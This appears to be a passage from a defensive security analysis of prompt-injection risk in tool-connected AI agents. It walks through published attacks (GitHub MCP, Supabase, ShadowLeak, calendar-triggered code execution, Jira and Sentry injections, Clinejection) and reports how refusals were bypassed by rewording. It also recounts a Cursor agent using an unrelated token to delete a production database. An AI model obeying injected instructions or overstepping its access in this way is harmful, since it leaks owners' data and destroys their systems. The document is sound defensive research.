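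| Stored state | Memories, files and records that the agent can write now and read later | Reads untrusted content, reads private data, stores text for later sessions |

To test a display, a defender can put an image hosted on a server the organisation controls into a harmless reply, then check whether the server receives a request. The test should cover the mobile app, notifications and log viewers as well as the main chat window. A similar test from inside the shell's environment can show whether connections and DNS lookups get out.

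An inventory of network egress has to include requests sent from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which a hostile email led the agent to send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no record of it.

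An agent's stored state includes more than its memory feature. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and an agent that can edit that file can change its own future instructions. Tickets, calendar entries and shared documents can have the same effect if the agent reads them again later.

If the sample office assistant's chat window loads images from any website, theft is possible with only the file reader and database, before the owner adds any connectors. That setup had seemed to have no exit. With all six tools, the window becomes a third exit beside the email sender and the URL fetcher, and the number of combinations for theft rises from 40 to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. Removing the email sender and the fetcher would still leave 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 combinations, because the fetcher is also one of the five sources of untrusted text. Stopping the window from loading outside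 images would remove an exit with little inconvenience to most users, though EchoLeak is a reason to check what the approved domains can forward.

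## Cases in which one connector made a new attack possible

A defender can check the rule for reachable outcomes against published attacks by comparing an agent's labels before and after its owner added a connector, to see whether the rule would have flagged the outcome. Most of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Two cases harmed real users: an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline, and an accident at the software company PocketOS that involved no attacker.

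### GitHub's server supplied the whole trifecta

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent tools to read issues, read files and propose changes in every repository that the user's credentials cover.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers posted a hostile issue on the public repository and asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the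 user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The attack required only this server's tools. Public issues supplied untrusted content, private repositories supplied private data, and the agent could publish that data in public pull requests. The label rule would have flagged the risk of data theft as soon as the user connected the server, even if the agent had no tools before. A defender who checked the server's tools one at a time could have approved them all, since reading issues, reading files and proposing changes are ordinary parts of a programmer's work.

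Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing the server alone, because the server worked as intended. Its main suggestion is to limit each session to one repository. An agent working in the public repository could still read strangers' issues and post publicly, but it would have no private code to leak. In a private repository, the agent could read the code but would normally see no text from strangers and have no public page to write to. This limit covers only GitHub's tools, so a web fetcher in the same session could bring in hostile text and send private code out.

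In August 2025, GitHub announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scan is free and covers data moving in both directions. It probably would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, because that attack exposed a salary, which does not resemble an access token.

### A Supabase table that customers could read

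Supabase provides databases for people who build apps, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use this server to steal data through Cursor, an AI code editor. Willison points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the server supplied all three parts of the trifecta by itself.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Customers wrote the messages in those tickets, and the same database holds private records. One message contains hostile text that instructs the agent to read private data and write it into a field the attacker can see.

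This way for data to leave is easy to overlook. A tool that writes to a database clearly changes state, but nothing in its name or inputs indicates an outside recipient. It sends data out only because the developer's app displays the field to customers. A defender who applies the label rule will predict the theft only if they know this about the app. Reading the tool's description is not enough.

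The connection also had more privileges than it needed. Row-level security, a database feature, limits which rows each user can see, but Cursor was connected through an administrative role that is exempt from those limits. A customer could therefore use the agent to obtain rows that they could not open directly. Supabase objects that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case.

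Supabase had already introduced a read-only mode, mainly to prevent agents from damaging data. According to Supabase's documentation, this mode runs queries as a database user who cannot write and disables eleven other tools that make changes. This blocks the route General Analysis used to get data out. Supabase recommends the mode, but the user has to switch it on. The agent can still read both the hostile message and the private records, so an attacker could steal the records if the agent has another way to send data out.

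Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers. A development database or an anonymised copy contains little worth stealing, so using one removes the label "reads private data". Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database. In September 2025 it said that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP.

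### Gmail added to ChatGPT's research agent

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends between five and 30 minutes browsing the web and then writes a report. Web pages gave it untrusted content, and its ability to open any address gave it a way to send data out. Apart from what users typed or uploaded, it had no private data until they connected a service such as Gmail:

L(T) contains "reads untrusted content" and "sends data out"

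L(T ∪ Gmail) contains both of these and "reads private data"

Theft therefore became possible when the user added Gmail. But the mailbox reader in the sample office assistant made no new outcomes possible, because the assistant could already read private files and had no way yet to send data out. How much a connector adds to the attack surface depends on what the agent can already do.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack this combination made possible. A user asks Deep Research to study the day's emails about a new employee. The mailbox contains a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker. The agent reads both, puts the employee's details into a URL on the attacker's server, and opens it.

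Radware's first attempts failed because the agent refused both a direct request to send personal details to an outside address and several disguised versions. The researchers then compiled their own inventory by asking the agent about its capabilities, and learned that it had a tool for opening web addresses directly. They concentrated on that tool as the way to get data out. After more partial failures, the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

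OpenAI already restricted which addresses ChatGPT's replies could load images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on September 3.

Deep Research already had untrusted content and an exit, so the label rule predicts that any other connector with private data would also complete the trifecta. Radware says the same pattern applies to services including Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, Notion and GitHub.

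Connecting Gmail to an agent with a memory can also let an attacker write to that memory. The Next Web describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers connected a test inbox to such an agent and emailed the inbox from another account. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user.

### A calendar entry that ran code

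Unlike stealing data, running a program on the user's computer does not require an attacker to have a way to send data out. Claude Desktop supports extensions, which are MCP servers that a user can install with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that these extensions run without a sandbox and with full privileges on the computer. One of them, Desktop Commander, can execute commands.

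In LayerX's demonstration, the user also had Google Calendar connected and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained an instruction to download and run some code, and Claude did so through the local extension. LayerX says Claude did not ask for confirmation.

If the user had connected the calendar first, adding Desktop Commander would have made it possible for an attacker to run code. Outsiders can put text in a calendar by sending invitations, and Desktop Commander can run code, which a calendar connector cannot do. A defender who checked only for the lethal trifecta could have missed this attack, but the two-label test for running an attacker's code covers it.

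LayerX gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counts 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users. Fewer people may be exposed to this particular attack, because it requires both a source of outside text and an extension that runs commands.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* (February 2026). LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a local program without the user's explicit consent. The host application could enforce this rule, but a user who keeps reminders to run a backup and wants Claude to act on them would then have to answer an extra prompt.

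### Jira and Sentry as new routes into coding agents

If the user had installed Desktop Commander before the calendar, the label rule would have flagged code execution earlier, because a tool that runs commands gets all six labels by default. Most coding agents start with all six labels, since they run commands, read private code, contact the web and download packages that contain text by strangers. Adding a connector to such an agent therefore makes no new outcome reachable under the label rule, but it can give an attacker a much easier way in.

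A Jira connector made a new attack on Cursor possible. Many companies automatically copy customers' emails from a support system such as Zendesk into Jira, where developers work on them as tickets. Anyone who can email the support address can therefore put text in front of a developer's agent. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a researcher asked Cursor to handle such a ticket, and Cursor found an access token in the project's code. Cursor could then send the token out in a web request or in a comment on the ticket, since some companies' systems copy ticket comments back to the customer.

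A second test targeted fake login details for Amazon's cloud service, which the researcher had stored outside the project. Cursor's External-File Protection setting did not prevent the agent from reading them. Cursor then prepared to send the details to an outside website, but the request did not go out automatically because the researcher had turned off the mode that lets Cursor act without approval. In both tests, Cursor refused the first attempts and complied after the researcher reworded the ticket.

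Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) treats the case as a toxic flow. Counting routes shows a change that doesn't appear in the union of the tools' labels. If Cursor had two sources of outside text, two sources of private data and two exits, it would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations for theft. Adding one more of each through Jira would raise the total to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, including a new one that starts with an email from a stranger.

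Cursor's developers told Zenity Labs that this was "a known issue". They advised users to choose MCP servers that access only trusted content and to list sensitive files that the agent should not read. The first recommendation is hard to follow if a company thinks of Jira as internal and has forgotten that messages sent to its support address end up there.

An agent can make a similar mistake with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. An app submits its reports with a public key that can write to Sentry but not read from it, so an outsider who finds the key can submit a false report. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how Tenet Security did this in June 2026. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix an error, the agent read the false report and ran the code it specified with the developer's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could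 Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that the agent could not tell the injected commands from Sentry's genuine advice on fixing errors.

Tenet also tested the attack outside its laboratory. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, and that agents at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology company, ran its test code. Sentry responded by adding a content filter, but SC Media notes that a broader fix is difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands.

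### Cline's issue-sorting agent and an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. The security researcher adnanthekhan reports in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent's tools included a shell, a file editor and a web fetcher.

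The label rule would have flagged code execution immediately, because the agent read text from strangers and also had a shell. The list of tools did not show what an attacker could reach after that. The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was an Anthropic API key.

The larger danger came from a build cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. The issue-sorting job could write to the cache, and a separate job read from it each night. That second job held the credentials for publishing test versions of Cline, so an attacker could use the first job to plant files in the cache and take over the second. The test credentials could also publish the main version, because the software registries did not separate the two. To predict this, a defender would have had to add a row for the cache under stored state and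 trace which other jobs used it.

The researcher reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and received no substantive answer to several follow-ups. The researcher published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. Two days later, Cline told the researcher it had revoked every old token.

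On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. That version stayed current for about eight hours, until Cline replaced it and revoked the token. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, Cline said it found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious.

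Nobody has established how the attacker obtained the token. The researcher found signs of cache tampering in failed jobs between January 31 and February 3, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. If so, the agent led to unwanted software reaching users who had never run it. The researcher proposed limiting the agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed, but Cline removed the agent altogether.

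### PocketOS and a token with too much power

An inventory can also help predict accidents. Sabotage by an attacker requires both the "reads untrusted content" and "changes state" labels, but an agent with only "changes state" can still destroy something by mistake.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a credential while working in the company's staging environment, a private copy for testing. The agent searched other files and found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider. It then deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single command.

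The agent did not need this token for its task. According to the AI Incident Database, the token was in an unrelated file, and the deletion disrupted the work of PocketOS and its customers for 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data. It also warns that some details come from the chatbot's account of what happened.

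A list of Cursor's tools would have suggested that the agent could damage the test copy. A row for the credentials the agent could reach could have revealed the danger to the live database, but only if somebody had checked what the token allowed. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not realise that it gave control over the whole cloud account, so a row that recorded only the token's purpose would also have missed the danger.

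Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar accident, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a show's finished season.

### Why successful attacks are a biased sample

Given a sufficiently complete inventory, the label rule accounts for all of these cases, but this is weaker evidence for its warnings than it may seem, because researchers publish the attacks that work. A team that fails to break into an agent usually doesn't report it, and the failures by Radware and Zenity Labs are on record only because a success followed. Many of the researchers who found these attacks also sell products for securing agents or browsers, which gives them a reason to look for striking examples.

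The cases indicate what share of successfully attacked agents the rule had flagged, but an owner wants to know how likely a flagged agent is to be attacked successfully. Suppose the rule flags 600 of 1,000 agents and attackers succeed against six, all of them flagged. The rule predicted every successful attack, but only 1% of the agents it flagged were attacked successfully. A rule that flagged all 1,000 agents would also have predicted all six attacks.

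Tenet's figures do not fill this gap. Dividing 100 companies by 2,388 organisations gives about 4%, but an organisation can have an exposed Sentry key without a coding agent that reads its error reports. The lack of known victims in the other demonstrations is not strong evidence of safety either, because a theft like ShadowLeak may leave no trace on the victim's own network.

Hindsight also makes the rule look better, because a Supabase table is easier to label as an exit after reading how General Analysis used it than while setting up a new app.

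Published cases are useful for exposing gaps in an inventory. A single case such as EchoLeak, in which data was stolen from an agent whose listed tools could not send data out, proves that the list was incomplete.

| Case | Tools before | Addition and the labels that mattered | Outcome | Would the label rule have predicted it? | Response | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | None needed | GitHub server: reads untrusted content, reads private data, sends data out | Theft of data | Yes | GitHub added secret scanning for public repositories | No, demonstration |
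| Supabase, mid-2025 | Cursor's own tools | Database server: reads untrusted content, reads private data, sends data out | Theft of data | Yes, if the defender knew that customers could read the field | Supabase recommends read-only mode and non-production data | No, demonstration |
| Jira, August 2025 | Cursor, with all six labels | Jira server: a new source of untrusted content | Theft of data | Yes, even before the addition | Cursor's developers gave users advice | No, demonstration |
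| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | Web browsing | Gmail: reads private data | Theft of data | Yes | OpenAI fixed it | No, demonstration |
| Claude Desktop, February 2026 | Calendar | Desktop Commander: runs code | Running an attacker's code | Yes | Anthropic declined to fix it | No, demonstration |
| Cline, February 2026 | No issue-sorting agent | Agent with a shell: reads untrusted content, runs code | Unauthorised software release | Code execution, yes; the release, only with the build cache in the inventory | Cline removed the agent and eventually revoked the token | Yes, unwanted software on users' computers |
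| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor's own tools | No connector, but a token within reach: changes state | Accidental deletion | Only with the token's real powers in the inventory | PocketOS recovered the data | Yes, 30 hours of disruption |
| Sentry, June 2026 | Coding agents, with all six labels | Sentry connection: a new source of untrusted content | Running an attacker's code | Yes, even before the addition | Sentry added a content filter | No known harm, but test code ran at more than 100 companies |

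## How well a dangerous combination predicts a successful attack

Published cases rarely include failed attacks. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the tools in advance and reporting every attempt. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, first posted in September 2025, did this for data theft through MCP servers. It labelled the tools on 1,360 servers, assembled ten sets that each had all the labels needed for theft, and attacked each set ten times.

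### From 12,230 tools to 1,062

The servers offered 12,230 tools. A language model used their descriptions and input schemas to pick out tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This step flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%.

The researchers then tried to confirm each label by running the tool. A program typed requests into a host application such as Cursor, naming the tool so that the agent would call it. Where possible, they planted marked text or fake secrets that they could recognise in the record of the conversation. They kept a tool's label only if the record showed that the tool had fetched outside text, read sensitive data or sent such data onward. Of all the tools, 1,062 passed, or 8.7% of the total and 19% of those flagged.

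Many of the other 4,604 never had a proper test, so they cannot all be counted as false alarms, although some probably cannot work as described. About 30% of the servers needed an access token for an outside service that was hard to join, for example because it required a credit card or a company login. Other servers depended on a particular database or desktop program, and several failed to run reliably even with the right set-up. The researchers give no count for each cause. If the flagged tools were spread evenly across the servers, missing tokens would explain about 1,700 of the 4,604.

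For a defender, 1,062 is a minimum, because a tool that the researchers could not start for lack of an account works for a customer who has one.

Of the confirmed tools, 487 brought in outside content, 406 read private data and 190 sent data out. Only 19 had more than one of these labels, and only two had all three. At most a handful of servers could supply a whole attack by themselves, so in this collection the danger came mainly from combining connectors. The number of possible three-tool chains is:

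487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180

At ten trials per chain and one minute per trial, a single computer would need more than 700 years to test all the chains. Testing the 40 combinations for theft in just one agent, the sample office assistant, would take less than seven hours at the same pace, but the results would apply to only one model and one wording of the attack.

### Ten chains that had every label

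The researchers chose mostly popular tools for the ten chains. They randomly combined tools from different servers for nine chains and took all three tools for the other from a single Microsoft 365 server.

| Source of hostile text | Private data | Way out | Thefts in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch (web page) | Local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| Playwright (web page) | Desktop Commander settings | Notion page | 7 |
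| HAL (web page) | Excel workbook | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web Fetcher (web page) | Slack channel history | Instantly campaign | 4 |
| Gmail message | Desktop Commander's record of recent tool calls | Issue created through Mcp-Proxy | 3 |
| Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
| GitMCP (web page) | Environment settings | Slack message | 2 |
| FireCrawl (web page) | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
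| Web Research (web page) | SQL database | Linear issue | 1 |
| Bright Data (web page) | Monday.com board | Discogs folder | 0 |

In each trial, the researchers put hostile text where the first tool would retrieve it, then made an ordinary request, such as asking Cursor to fetch a certain page. They counted a theft only if the private data reached its destination. Cursor used its default model setting and ran the tool calls without asking for approval.

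Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, so the label rule predicted well whether an attack was possible. It was much less useful for predicting how often an attack would work, because all ten chains had the same three labels but their success rates ranged from 0% to 80%. The overall rate was 36% across 100 trials.

The chain that never leaked went from web pages to work plans to the names of folders in a music collection. The researchers think it failed because these functions are unrelated, which made it hard to lead the model naturally from one tool to the next. That is plausible, but ten chains are too few to separate this effect from others. Linear and Monday.com both manage projects, but the chain that joined them succeeded only twice. A less obvious chain, from Desktop Commander's settings to a Notion page, succeeded seven times.

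The music chain may still be vulnerable. An attack that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so a defender who sees ten failures should keep the outcome on the list.

The results support the prediction that a full set of labels makes theft possible. The researchers did not test any incomplete chains, so the results are not evidence for or against the prediction that a missing label makes theft impossible.

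### The same tools with different models

In a second experiment, the researchers tested one chain with different models. The chain was a web fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail sender, a common set-up for office work. They tried it in five host applications with three styles of hostile text (forceful, polite and encoded), and ran five trials of each combination. Adding up the results for each model gives the following totals.

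| Model | Thefts | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |

An inventory of tools would be the same in every row, so a defender who knew only the tools could not have told an agent that leaked three times out of four from one that never leaked.

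The researchers conclude that a given model behaves similarly in different applications, which holds for most of the models but not for GPT-4.1. It failed 9 times in 15 trials in Codex, but only 3 times in 60 trials across the other four applications. The harness around a model can evidently matter too, perhaps because of its standing instructions or how it presents tool results.

Even the two perfect scores do not rule out a successful attack. If every trial had the same chance of success and did not affect the others, 75 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to the three texts in the experiment, which the researchers wrote in advance and did not reword when a model refused. In contrast, the attacks on ACaM's test agents succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only after some rewording.

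### Injection success rates in late 2026

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models have since faced larger tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models, then selected 1,804 that worked against many of those models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data or sending money.

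| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The figures are the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model still makes a large difference.

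The kind of task also affects how often attacks succeed. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called ordinary tools. An agent like the office assistant is closest to the last group.

Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose how to present the results. Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody had adapted these attacks to the models in the table.

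According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections, in which the attacker types the prompt, and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's, because the models faced different attacks.

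### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist those attacks and still fall for new ones. Its system card therefore includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on a set of scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs Shade against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

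Gray Swan used two versions of Shade for coding agents. The stronger version had trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models used extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
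|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The injection success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although the model and the scenarios stayed the same. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, so an owner who reads that a model resists 97% of attacks also needs to know how hard the attackers tried.

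Probes, an additional safeguard, check tool output for text that looks like an injected instruction. They reduced the share of successful attempts for every model, but with 200 attempts the stronger Shade still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios.

When a safety filter detects cyberattack-related content in a request to Claude Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger Shade, and every successful attack counted in Fable 5.1's figures came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the filter may send it the more dangerous attacks. An owner who writes "Claude Fable 5.1" in an inventory may not know which model will read the hostile text, so the entry should include any fallback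 models.

Anthropic considers the Shade tests much harsher than real conditions. A real attacker usually does not know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The risk of detection is lower for widely sold products, since an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private. Radware refined its ShadowLeak attack through repeated tests of this kind. The attacker must still guess what is in the victim's mailbox and which other connectors the victim uses.

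Results also depend on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With "auto mode", which combines probes with a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, none succeeded. However, the attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who practised against auto mode might do better.

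### How a low rate adds up

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of an eventual success. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the others.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
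|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-6 Sol's score implies an attack success rate of 2.87%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once by the 24th attempt, and about a 95% chance by the 100th.

An attacker can spread attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions, the attacker can expect one success on average, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63.2%. It would be lower if the agents tended to follow or ignore the instructions together, as agents with the same model might.

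The independence assumption can be far off in practice. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, while the formula predicts near certainty. Opus 5 showed a similar pattern in Anthropic's newer test of 14 such scenarios. Five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, although the formula predicts that five successes would be spread over about four.

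An average success rate can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works in half of all scenarios and works 2% of the time in the other half. The average rate is 1%, and a formula that applies this rate to every scenario predicts at least one success within 100 attempts in 63% of them. The true figure is 43%, because repetition doesn't help where the attack never works.

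The formula's answer can also be too low if the success rate was measured with fixed texts, because an attacker who changes the wording after each refusal may have a better chance at the 50th attempt than at the first. Detection can also stop the attacker before all the attempts are made. The formula is best used as a rough guide to why "99.9% safe" is a weaker assurance for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages than for one that reads ten.

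### Which conclusions the labels support

A missing label rules out an outcome only if the labelling is complete. *Parasites in the Toolchain* labels URL fetchers as tools that bring in text, but not as tools that send data out. A defender relying on these labels would conclude that data theft is impossible for an agent with only a web fetcher and a file reader. But a fetcher that accepts any address can also send data out, so those two tools are enough for theft. The paper's counts of 190 tools that send data out and 37.6 million chains are therefore probably too low.

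A full set of labels supports the claim that an attack is possible. The nine successful chains are good evidence for this, especially since the researchers combined most of the tools at random and did not tune the hostile text through repeated trials.

For likelihood, a defender needs three further quantities. The chance of a theft in one session is the product of the chance that hostile text reaches the model, the chance that the model then follows it, and the chance that nobody stops the resulting tool call. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are 5%, 2% and 50%:

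0.05 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or one session in 2,000

The tools provide some evidence about the first quantity, because strangers can write to a mailbox more easily than to a company database. The second depends on the model, the attacker and the task.

The third factor depends largely on whether a person reviews the calls. The researchers switched approvals off to measure what was technically possible, so their success rates do not apply directly to users who check each action. But according to Anthropic figures cited in the study, about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let their agent act without any approvals. For them, unless an automatic safeguard blocks the attack, the last factor in the example is 100%, and the risk doubles to one session in 1,000. If the attacker is also skilled enough to raise the model's failure rate from 2% to 50%, the same tools carry a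 risk of one session in 40.

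## Capability-based security: tying each action to a specific grant

A more resistant model or a careful reviewer makes a theft less likely but still possible. Capability-based security tries to make it impossible while letting the agent keep its tools, by tying each action to a right that somebody granted for that purpose. The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Since the 1970s, researchers in this field have studied how far it is possible to predict who will end up with which rights.

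### The safety problem

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, for instance "read" or "own". Commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

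The safety problem is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it. The analyst first removes the trusted subjects, because an owner who can grant a right would make almost every system "unsafe". For example, if Sam lets Joe read a file, the analyst deletes Sam's row and checks whether Joe could pass the right on to someone else.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right can leak. They constructed a table that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can run any computer program. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's memory, rights represent the symbols in those cells, and commands carry out the machine's steps. One right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether that will happen.

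This result rules out a single method for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. If the commands cannot create new subjects or objects, an algorithm exists, though it is probably too slow for large systems. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* notes that readers often misunderstand the proof to mean that safety is never decidable, and cites at least three protection systems for which it is.

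The take-grant model is a system with an easy answer. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that the time needed to solve the safety problem for it grows only in proportion to the system's size. The model is a graph with an arrow for each set of rights that one party has over another. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists the only four ways to change the arrows:

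- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can make something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

Roughly, a right can reach a new party only along a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, so a program can search the graph for such a chain. This works even though subjects can create any number of new objects.

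The PocketOS accident fits this model. The Cursor agent could read a file containing a cloud token, which amounts to a "take" right over the file's contents, and the token gave control of the live database. A search of the graph would have found the path from the agent to the database if someone had recorded both links.

Information can also move without any transfer of rights, and Bishop gives separate rules for this. If one party can write to a mailbox and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second. If a party can read one thing and write to another, it can carry information between them. An indirect prompt injection that steals data uses both routes. A stranger writes to the mailbox the agent reads, then the agent reads customer records and writes to a place the stranger can see. Nobody's rights have changed, so a log of permission changes would not record the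 theft.

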